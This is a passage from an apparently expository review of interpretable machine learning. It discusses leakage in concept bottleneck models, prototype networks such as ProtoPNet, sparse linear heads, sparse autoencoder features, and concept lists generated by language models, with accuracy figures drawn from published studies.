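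Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They also add random noise to the units. In the two-species example, the penalty would pull "red wing" to +3 for both species, and the noise would drown any small difference that remained. The table gives the accuracies with their strongest penalty, using deliberately incomplete lists:

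| Task | Ordinary concept bottleneck | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object (first collection) | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shape of an object (second collection) | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Bird species | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Type of animal | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The concepts in the first two tasks contain little information about shape, so almost all of the ordinary model's accuracy there came from leakage. The bird and animal concepts are informative, and removing the leakage lowered accuracy by only two to four points. The penalty barely affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds.

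Another approach is to let the missing information through openly, in a separate channel of unnamed units. With such a channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues' model got 92.4% of the clothing right, about as many as an ordinary network. To stop the head from ignoring the concepts, they switched the whole channel off at random during training. They then measured how much of the model's predictive power came from the concepts:

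concept share = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_u),

where φ_c and φ_u are the contributions of the concepts and the unnamed channel. They recommend a share above one half.

The channel's output varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts can't tell apart, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. A user could therefore know for which types of clothing the concepts are nearly the whole explanation, which is more useful than a single score for the model.

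Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, hide the extra information better. They represent each concept by a list of numbers, often 16, instead of a single score. The network computes one list v⁺ for "present" and another v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻.

Both lists depend on the image, so two birds with red wings can have different versions of v⁺, and the head can use the difference to tell the species apart. A correction sets p to 0 or 1 but doesn't change the lists, so the extra information remains and accuracy usually improves. The user sees "red wing: yes", while the head receives 16 unnamed numbers. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, these models often retained more irrelevant information than ordinary concept bottleneck models, and sometimes more than networks with no concepts.

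### Is some leakage harmless?

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop concept embedding models, argued that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He pointed out that real concept lists are incomplete and that few people will use a model that loses 26 points of accuracy to avoid leakage.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that R, the part of the representation that corrections don't change, contains nearly everything the image reveals about the outcome beyond the concepts, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept is in the part that a correction changes. In the two-species example, the model could score "red wing" at 1 for both species and use an unnamed unit to tell them apart. It would then always be right, and correcting the wing score would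 not reduce its accuracy.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training objective the error on the outcome when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones and R is unchanged. The bird model with 500 unnamed units, which got 73.3% right, was trained with this term. It predicted the 22 named concepts about as well as the independent model did (AUROC 0.937 against 0.939), and it benefited from corrections.

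He also compared the two models' heads by listing the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the extra term, the average was 2.0. He therefore questions why one head should be called interpretable and the other not.

Comparing only the largest weights ignores the combined effect of the small ones. If every input is 1, five weights of 2 add up to 10, while 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25. The unnamed units must have a large combined effect, because they account for most of the model's 26 extra points. When two species share all 22 named concepts, only the unnamed units provide a legitimate basis for choosing between them, so the list of top concepts would not explain the choice.

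Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. I think this confuses explaining why the bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer.

A model without leakage may get the species wrong, but its concepts and weights fully explain its prediction. If the model also has 500 unnamed units, the named concepts and their weights explain only part of the prediction.

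In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. Their proof uses the "same or different" comparison from the two-pixel task.

Suppose the outcome is Y = C + 3U, where C is a listed concept, U is an unlisted factor, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network's prediction of C, Ĉ, is wrong 10% of the time. The unnamed unit Z stores 0 if Ĉ and U are the same and 1 if they differ, and the head computes U by comparing Z with Ĉ.

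When C = 1 and U = 0, the outcome is 1. If the network wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0, then Z = 0, and the head correctly computes U = 0 and predicts 0, an error of 1. If a user then corrects Ĉ to 1, Z is still 0, so the head wrongly computes U = 1 and predicts 4, an error of 3. Over all cases, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

Localisation holds exactly in this example. Sufficiency doesn't quite hold, but the shortfall shrinks as the network's mistakes become rarer, and a larger multiplier on U can keep the harm as large as one likes. Keeping the harm large in this way requires an outcome with no upper limit. If the outcome is yes or no, correcting a concept that is wrong in 10% of cases can change at most 10% of the answers.

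Verghese and colleagues then measured the harm on bird data, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss slightly. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. This matters because a busy user will correct only two or three concepts.

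They reduced the share to 51.4%, and kept accuracy at about 78%, by also penalising every step at which one more correction raises the loss. The harm was small even before this change. The worst average increase in loss was about 0.005, and the new penalty cut it to 0.0004. These are averages over all the test photographs, so the loss may have risen much more for individual birds. The harm was also greater for less complete lists, which Espinosa Zarlenga's defence is about.

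### What the readable head explains

With independent training and yes-or-no concepts, the head accurately shows how the species follows from the concept answers, and a reader can check the arithmetic. But most of the mistakes happen earlier, when the network predicts the concepts. In Margeloiu and colleagues' knee experiment, the same head had an error of 0.16 with the true concepts and 0.44 with the predicted ones, so using the true concepts removes almost seven-eighths of the squared error. On the full bird list, the true concepts are enough to identify every species, so all of a well-fitted head's errors come from the concept-predicting network, which nobody can read.

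A network can also predict a concept correctly without relying on the relevant part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They acknowledge that saliency maps are unreliable, but the bird labels give another reason for suspicion. Every bird of a species has the same labels, even if its wing is hidden in the photograph, so a network can score well by recognising the species first and deriving the wing colour from it. The head would then only be using the concepts to recover the species that the network had already recognised.

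Koh and colleagues trained models on images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, such as robins against the sky, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63% of the test images. The independent model did better but was still wrong on 48%, twice its error rate on the original photographs, and its error rate on the concepts also doubled, to 7.2%. Inspecting its readable weights would not have revealed the problem, because the fault lay in the concept predictor.

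Users can check the concepts that the network predicts. A radiologist can look at an X-ray and see whether the joint space is narrow, without knowing how the network decided that it was. This works only for concepts that people can judge, and it takes time. A radiologist who checks all ten concepts on every X-ray does much the same work as the physician who graded the cells in Wisconsin. To save that work, a hospital has to know which concepts the network predicts reliably on the hospital's images, and it can find out only by having people label a sample of those images.

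## Can a simple model use features that the network found for itself?

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts and thousands of images labelled with those concepts. An ordinary network learns its own features during training without such a list, and its last layer is already a linear model of those features. Several groups have therefore kept the network's features and tried to make only the last layer interpretable. This usually lowers accuracy by a few points. The harder problem is finding out what the features represent, because nobody chose them.

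### Birds that look like other birds

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced a network called ProtoPNet. The network stores small pieces of training photographs, called prototypes, and identifies the bird in a new photograph by how closely parts of the photograph resemble the prototypes.

The convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each described by 128 to 512 numbers. A prototype p is a list of the same length. For every cell z, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and converts it into a similarity score,

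s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. Only the highest of the 49 scores counts, so each prototype contributes one number per photograph, wherever in the frame the match occurs.

Each of the 200 bird species has ten prototypes, so the classification head receives 2,000 similarity scores. It computes a weighted sum of them for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker's head, and its wing scored 4.4 against a stored wing. A user can see both pairs of pictures and the points for each pair.

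Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together. The objective penalises wrong answers, and it also favours photographs that have some cell close to a prototype of their own species and no cell close to those of other species. At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, which supplies the picture. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it leaves confident correct predictions unchanged. The last stage adjusts the head and pushes the weights between each species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so that explanations rarely take the form "it is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a jay".

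They compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same convolutional layers:

| Convolutional layers | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The largest loss is 3.5 points, and the best ProtoPNet is 2.1 points behind the best ordinary network. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. The result is still a single scoring sheet, with 30 prototypes per species, just as adding the scores of several EBMs gives another GAM. But combining three ordinary networks would probably have raised their accuracy too.

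These figures also come from photographs cropped to the bird, using boxes people drew. On whole photographs, single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and three together scored 80.8%. The best of the other networks in the comparison reached 86.5%.

### When the network and the viewer see different likenesses

The network matches two patches when the lists of numbers it computes for them are close. Someone who looks at the patches will assume that they were matched for a visible feature, such as a red crown. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the similarity the network computes agrees with the similarity people see.

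Researchers picked half of the bird species at random and compressed all the training photographs of those species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people barely notice. The three ProtoPNets they trained on these photographs identified 80% to 82% of test birds when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% when all the test photographs were uncompressed. A similar pattern could easily arise in training data by accident, for instance if two hospitals supplied scans of different diseases in different formats.

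Photographs of the other half of the species were identical in both tests, so the compressed half must account for the whole loss. Accuracy on those species fell by roughly 63 to 72 points, much more than those averages suggest. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression to identify the species, yet the explanations showed heads and wings. A viewer sees each prototype only as a patch of bird, and so cannot tell from it that the network is responding to JPEG artefacts.

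In another test, Hoffmann and colleagues added faint noise to photographs, changing each brightness value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They could make a network match a stored bird's head to the new bird's stomach with a very high similarity score, while the species prediction stayed correct. They moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93% with another. Someone has to design this noise, so the result matters less in ordinary use than the compression test.

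Both problems have partial remedies. Compressing random training photographs from every species removed the shortcut, and accuracy was then 75% to 78% with or without compression. The similarity scores also became steadier, though they still shifted more than a person would expect. Training on deliberately disturbed photographs cut the success rate of the noise to 34% and 27%, but also cut accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 points.

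### Birds that look like cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a later version of ProtoPNet that uses a transformer, to recognise birds. They then replaced each of its prototypes with the nearest match among patches of car photographs and retrained the head. Accuracy on birds fell from 84.5% to 77.8% for the smallest of three networks, but only from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 87.2% to 85.7% for the other two. One of the retrained models recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

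The swap changed the similarity scores as well as the pictures, and the head could adapt to the new scores. A head that receives 2,000 similarity scores can probably recover much of the underlying representation, even if the scores measure distances to an almost arbitrary set of points. Similarly, scores on 100 meaningless concepts were enough to tell most odd digits from even ones. The experiment shows that a model can be accurate, and can compute its answer from prototypes exactly as described, when a reader can learn almost nothing about birds from those prototypes. Because the head could adapt, the experiment doesn't prove that a normally trained ProtoViT ignores beaks and wings.

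Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They still consider prototypes useful for examining a network, like any other visualisation. They also think concept bottleneck models are harder to fool in this way, because labelled concepts replace the projection step.

Some newer designs address the mismatch. PIP-Net trains its features so that two altered versions of the same photograph produce the same prototypes, and it has no projection step to exploit. Its designers also meant it to abstain on unfamiliar images, but when Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and X-rays, the models treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. Another method, ProtoPDebug, lets people reject bad prototypes during training, which brings back some of the human labour that prototypes were supposed to save.

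### What people make of prototypes

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a small user study in which 15 people saw the prototypes for ten everyday categories, such as snowmobiles, and guessed the category. They were right 98% of the time with prototypes from ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with those from ProtoTree, which arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree.

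The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because every ProtoPNet prototype is a piece of a photograph from its own category, so people can recognise the category without learning anything about the network. When the participants judged the prototypes one by one, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also looked at what the prototypes matched. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and sometimes the whole vehicle. Many prototypes were near-duplicates, and some showed only background. The cause is clearest in a set of artificial images where each category had two shapes of its own. Both prototypes for a category matched the same shape, because one shape was enough to identify the category and nothing in training required the prototypes to cover both.

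Prototypes for text have the same weakness. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) classified film reviews by their similarity to stored reviews, using sentence features from pretrained language models. To improve the explanations, they marked the words that contributed most to each match. Deleting those words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 53 percentage points on average, while keeping only those words lowered it by less than three. This test gives better evidence than a plausible picture because it measures the effect on the prediction. Even so, Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on a black-box encoder and is less accurate than the best unrestricted classifiers.

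### Twenty features instead of 2,048

A simpler method leaves the network's features unchanged and reduces the number that its head uses. ResNet-50, a common image network, describes a photograph with 2,048 features, and its head has a weight for each feature in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, or about two million weights in all. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) fitted a new head to these features with a penalty that is mostly or partly L1, which drives most weights to zero. With about 20 features per category, the new head reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the original.

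A loss of 1.8 points is small for a hundredfold reduction. The new head's most important features also explain far more of its behaviour:

| Features used on ImageNet | Original head | Sparse head |
|---|---|---|
| All of its features | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Only the ten largest weights per category | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Everything except those ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

An explanation that lists only the original head's top ten features omits so much that the remaining features can classify over half the photographs by themselves. The sparse head uses little beyond its top ten. The difference was larger for a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Limiting the heads to their top five features cut the original's accuracy from 91.5% to 53.1%, which is close to guessing, but left the sparse head's at 90.4%.

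Sparsity lowered accuracy more on a set of photographs of ten types of place, from 83.3% to 77.4%. On a task of detecting insults, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 77.1%, presumably because the smaller head fitted less noise.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the model's scores. They showed online workers pictures of five features that the head used for an unnamed category, along with the features' weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that category. The workers chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the original; guessing would give 33%.

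The practical results are more persuasive. One language model for detecting toxic comments had been given extra training so that mentions of religion or nationality would not count as signs of toxicity. Its sparse head showed that such words now counted as strong evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to correctly flagged comments caused 74% of them to be classified as non-toxic. The figure for the original head was 62%, but its long list of weights had hidden the fault. On ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse head's mistakes. Workers shown a picture of that feature said it matched the misclassified photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

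The weak point of this approach is the images used to show what a feature represents. A network's features have no labels, so Wong and colleagues showed the workers in both tests artificial images generated to activate a feature strongly. Images generated from a standard network are often hard to interpret. The clearer examples in their paper come from a network trained to resist small disturbances to its input, which classifies only 61% of ImageNet images correctly even before its head is simplified.

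### Splitting features that mean several things

One reason that a feature can be hard to describe is that it responds to unrelated things. Many researchers think that networks represent more concepts than they have units, by letting each unit take part in several. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites the network's activations a (the numbers in one of its layers) as a longer list h in which few entries are active, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

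h = max(0, W_E(a − b) + b_E), â = W_D h + b.

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most entries of h at zero. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognisable thing. The objective does not include the outcome, so the features are "not conditioned on relevance to the task" (*Concept frustration*, 2026).

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) used such features to choose the concepts for a bottleneck model. They showed a language model, GPT-4.1, images that did and did not activate each feature and had it propose a name. They treated each name as only a guess about what the feature does, so they didn't feed the features straight into the head. Instead, they had GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images for each named concept and trained a new layer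 to predict those labels. The head then used the predicted concepts.

They controlled how many concepts each decision used by counting how many it takes to make up 95% of the total contributions to a category's score:

| Task | Ordinary network | About 5 concepts | Average over 5 to 30 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

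The losses with five concepts are 3.0, 6.6 and 4.0 points. Earlier methods that started from a language model's list of concepts lost more at the same level of sparsity. The readable head also helped to correct one mistake. The model classified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and removing that concept gave the right diagnosis.

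To check how much the names mattered, De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words and repeated the labelling and training. The real names gave clearly better accuracy with three to five concepts per decision, but random words did about as well with ten or more. With that many concepts, leakage can produce the accuracy regardless of their names, so the small gap between 73.7% and 74.2% on birds may separate a partly meaningful explanation from a meaningless one. They also concede that random words do much better than chance even with few concepts, and that the step that predicts the concepts remains a black box.

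### Do the separated features make learning easier?

If a sparse autoencoder recovers the features that a network uses to represent the world, simple models should learn faster from those features than from the network's raw activations. Ng's theorem gives a reason to expect this, provided that the autoencoder's features are the right input variables.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran this test on the activations of language models. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and fitted logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared this with methods that used the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and boosted trees.

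They then asked whether adding the autoencoder features as an option would help an analyst who chooses the best method on validation data. The analyst would have picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data would have fallen slightly. The result was similar when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, or the test sentences differed in style or language from the training ones, plain logistic regression on the activations did better on average than using the autoencoder features.

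This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that current autoencoders find the right columns, since the right columns should help most when data is scarce. It is weaker evidence against using autoencoder features in an interpretable head. Ordinary logistic regression on activations assigns weights to thousands of unnamed numbers, and some users would accept a slightly lower score to get 16 features with descriptions. The descriptions were useful in some cases. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", the top features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. On two tasks with altered test sentences, dropping the features that looked irrelevant raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052.

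### Rules for a network's features on tables

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) applies the same idea to tables, where the original columns already have names. It trains an ordinary neural network, fits a sparse autoencoder to the last hidden layer, and retrains the final weights. The autoencoder's decoder and the network's head are both linear, so multiplying their weights gives a single linear head that takes the autoencoder's features as input. To describe a feature, the system looks for a short rule that picks out rows in which the feature is strongly active.

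These are macro F1 scores (higher is better):

| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Bank customer leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
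| Phase of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Rating of a car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab matches or beats both readable models on every dataset, with a very large lead on the gesture dataset. But the comparison leaves out GAMs, which are the strongest readable competitors on many tabular datasets. In TabArena, an EBM, which is a type of GAM, closed most of the gap between logistic regression and a neural network on the bank customer dataset, so XNNTab's advantage there might disappear if a GAM were included.

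The explanations are also less complete than the scores suggest. One feature in the income model has the rule "not married, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education". Every training row that fits the rule activates the feature strongly, but the rule covers only 61% of the rows that activate it strongly. The other 39% activate it for some other reason, and the head still counts the feature for those rows. Across the income features that Elhadri and colleagues list, coverage ranges from 24% to 82%.

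About 29 features are active in a typical income prediction, and several of their rules differ mainly in the age limit. The forest model averages 115 active features. The spam model comes closest to being readable, with about three per email. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, though they acknowledge that the rules are added afterwards and that some features have none. They don't report how accurate the head would be if it received the yes-or-no answers to the rules instead of the activations, which would be a useful check.

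### Why learned features need not be nameable

These difficulties have a common mathematical source. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a learner cannot identify the separate factors behind data from the data alone. It also needs labels or some assumption about the factors and how they produce the data.

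Suppose that a set of photographs shows a lamp whose height a and brightness b vary independently. Measure each on a scale where it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair is then proportional to e^(−(a² + b²)/2). Now mix the two factors, as in the rotated tables:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

Since u² + v² = a² + b², the pair (u, v) has the same distribution as (a, b), and u and v are also independent. A program that draws the photographs from height and brightness could instead start with u and v and convert them back to height and brightness before drawing. Both methods produce the same photographs with the same frequencies, so no number of unlabelled photographs can distinguish between them, even though "height plus brightness" is not a property that anyone would name.

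The same argument works for factors that don't follow bell curves. One can stretch each factor's scale until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching, so the theorem covers any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. They found that the random starting point and the settings often affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

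Category labels are of limited help in finding which directions in the network's feature space are worth naming. A linear head predicts equally well when the features are rotated, just as logistic regression did on rotated tables, so its accuracy doesn't show which directions those are.

Sparse autoencoders also assume that most features are zero for any given input, which can distinguish the original features from rotated ones. Suppose each photograph contains either a fish or a wheel, so that the true features are (1, 0) or (0, 1). Rotating these features would increase the L1 penalty used to encourage sparsity, so the original features have the lower penalty. For the lamp, the penalty is the same on average for both pairs, because every lamp has some height and some brightness, and the absolute values of u and v are as large on average as those of a and b. Sparsity is therefore a sensible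 assumption for things that are usually absent, like fish, but less suitable for quantities that are always present, such as age and blood pressure.

### The right number of variables, without their names

One test is to use physical systems for which people already know a good set of variables. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University trained networks on videos of moving systems without giving them any physics. One system was a double pendulum, a swinging arm with a second arm hanging from its end. Four numbers describe its state completely: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing.

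The network received consecutive video frames and had to predict the next ones, with all the information it used passing through a layer of 64 numbers. A geometric method then estimated how many independent directions those lists of 64 numbers varied in. For the double pendulum, the estimate was about 4.7, reasonably close to four. A second network compressed the 64 numbers to four, which were enough to predict the motion. The same procedure gave about eight variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but neither system has an agreed list of variables for comparison.

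The researchers then tried to identify the network's four variables for the pendulum. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. They compared the other two with angular and linear speeds, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations, and found no good match. Any smooth, reversible mixture of the four standard variables contains the same information about the pendulum's future, so training the network to predict the video did not favor the variables physicists use. Mixing does not change the number of variables, so the network could get the count nearly right without finding variables that physicists could name.

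## Can language models supply the meaningful features?

Unlike the network trained on the pendulum videos, a language model works with features that have names from the start. In the earlier examples, people proposed the features and scored each case on them, as the Wisconsin physicians scored cells. A language model can do both jobs, and a simple model then makes a prediction from the scores.

*What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on labelling texts for social science, separates errors that come from an incomplete definition from errors in applying one. A better language model would apply a definition more accurately, but it couldn't settle whether a silent vigil counts as a protest if the researchers hadn't decided.

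### Concepts for photographs

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built concept bottleneck models without human labels for the concepts. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the most important features of each category, the things usually seen around it and the broader groups it belongs to. They then used filters to remove long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to a category's name, because using the concept "lemon" to explain a prediction of "lemon" would be uninformative.

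The method scores the photographs with CLIP, a network that turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how well the lists match. It trains one unit per concept to track CLIP's scores, then adds a linear layer with 25 to 35 weights per category to classify the photographs.

| Task | Concepts | Ordinary network | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% |
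| 100 kinds of object | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| Bird species | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Types of place | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% |

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, used CLIP's scores directly. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each category, and a program cut them into short phrases and kept 50 that were distinctive and varied. Averaged over eleven tasks, the resulting model (LaBo) was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With only one training photograph per category, LaBo did better than the linear classifier, at 63.4% against 51.7%. GPT-3's pairing of phrases with categories gave the head sensible starting weights, which matter most when training data is scarce.

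Yang and colleagues also asked people whether the phrases fitted the pictures. For each phrase, people looked at the ten photographs that CLIP matched to it most strongly, and on average they agreed with 14% of the matches. When they looked at photographs of the category that the phrase was supposed to describe, they thought it applied to 24%. The photographs in two of the eleven collections have very low resolution, which explains part of the low agreement. But some phrases describe nothing visible, such as "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", which is one of the top three for the Arctic tern.

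*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a similar mismatch on birds. CLIP's concept scores were only 24.4% accurate, but the model built on them identified species with 75.8% accuracy. This suggests that the scores contain information other than whether a bird has the named features.

### Why random words work almost as well

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, replaced each of GPT-3's phrases with one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 random phrases, a classifier distinguished 200 bird species as accurately as it did with GPT-3's phrases. With 256 it was still competitive, but with 64 it was much worse.

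To see how this can happen, suppose CLIP described each picture by only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and that the best way to tell two species apart was the difference z₁ − z₂. Two meaningless phrases might have the scores

s₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ + 3z₂.

A linear head can recover the difference exactly, because 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ = z₁ − z₂. This would work even if the phrases were "foot loud" and "Tuesday gravel", as long as there were as many phrases as numbers and their scores were different mixtures of those numbers. A long concept list is therefore much like the rotated tables, in which every column was a mixture and no information was lost.

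Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved the general version. Let a network describe each picture by d numbers, and let k concepts be random mixtures of them. For any linear classifier with weights w on the original numbers, the best imitation that uses only the concepts has an average squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and zero for k ≥ d,

where λ is the largest variance of the d numbers in any direction. CLIP's lists in Yan and colleagues' experiment had 512 entries, which is why 512 random phrases lost nothing. LaBo used 10,000 phrases for the birds, so its accuracy there is almost no evidence that the phrases were apt.

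Yan and colleagues also tried lists of similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". Long lists of these did worse than random words, because the phrases' scores are nearly the same and so preserve less information about the image. Short lists did better than random words, because wing colour is relevant to birds.

A classifier using 16 of GPT-3's phrases, scored by CLIP, identified 48.6% of the birds, slightly more than the 47.4% identified using 312 yes-or-no attributes labelled by people. Yan and colleagues blame noise in the human labels, but leakage through CLIP's continuous scores probably contributed too.

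A better-known result with random words is weaker evidence about bottlenecks. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP without further training, using it to pick the category name that best matched a picture. Earlier work had raised CLIP's accuracy by adding GPT-3's descriptions to the names, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". Across eight image collections, the descriptions raised accuracy from 57.3% to 58.6%, and random words and letters raised it by the same amount. Averaging over several wordings evidently produced most of the gain. But every prompt still included the category's name, so the models never had to recognise a waffle from its description alone. Stating in the prompt that the categories were foods or breeds of pet did help, because it resolved ambiguous names such as "boxer".

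### Five concepts per decision

If meaningless concepts work because the lists are long, shortening the lists should make them less accurate. Srivastava and colleagues limited each category to an average of five concepts with non-zero weights and compared three sources of concepts: random mixtures, the label-free method and their own VLG-CBM. In VLG-CBM, a language model still proposes the concepts, but an object detector must find each one somewhere in the training photographs and draw a box around it. VLG-CBM drops concepts that the detector never finds, such as "loud music".

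| Task | Network that supplies the features | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Bird species | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Bird species | Trained on these birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

On ImageNet, real concepts now clearly beat random ones. But in the last row, where the underlying network had already learned to separate the bird species, five random mixtures per species reached 68.9%, well above the label-free method and only seven points below VLG-CBM. Because the network can provide this accuracy without meaningful concepts, a limit of five is a good test only if a paper also reports the random baseline for the same network.

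Showing users only the top five concepts does not replace training a model with that limit. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per species in models trained without the limit, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's.

Researchers now use such controls more often. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes random phrases as a baseline, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept values among the images before training. The label-free method leaked strongly in the shuffling test because its head could recover the category from the continuous scores.

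### Questions about a clinical note

A written note suits this approach better than a photograph, because people have already put much of what matters into words. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, had a language model answer questions such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" about hospital notes, then fitted logistic regression to the answers. They used Flan-T5, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computer, so no patient data has to leave the building. For each question they recorded either a plain yes or no, or the probability

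p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as its next output.

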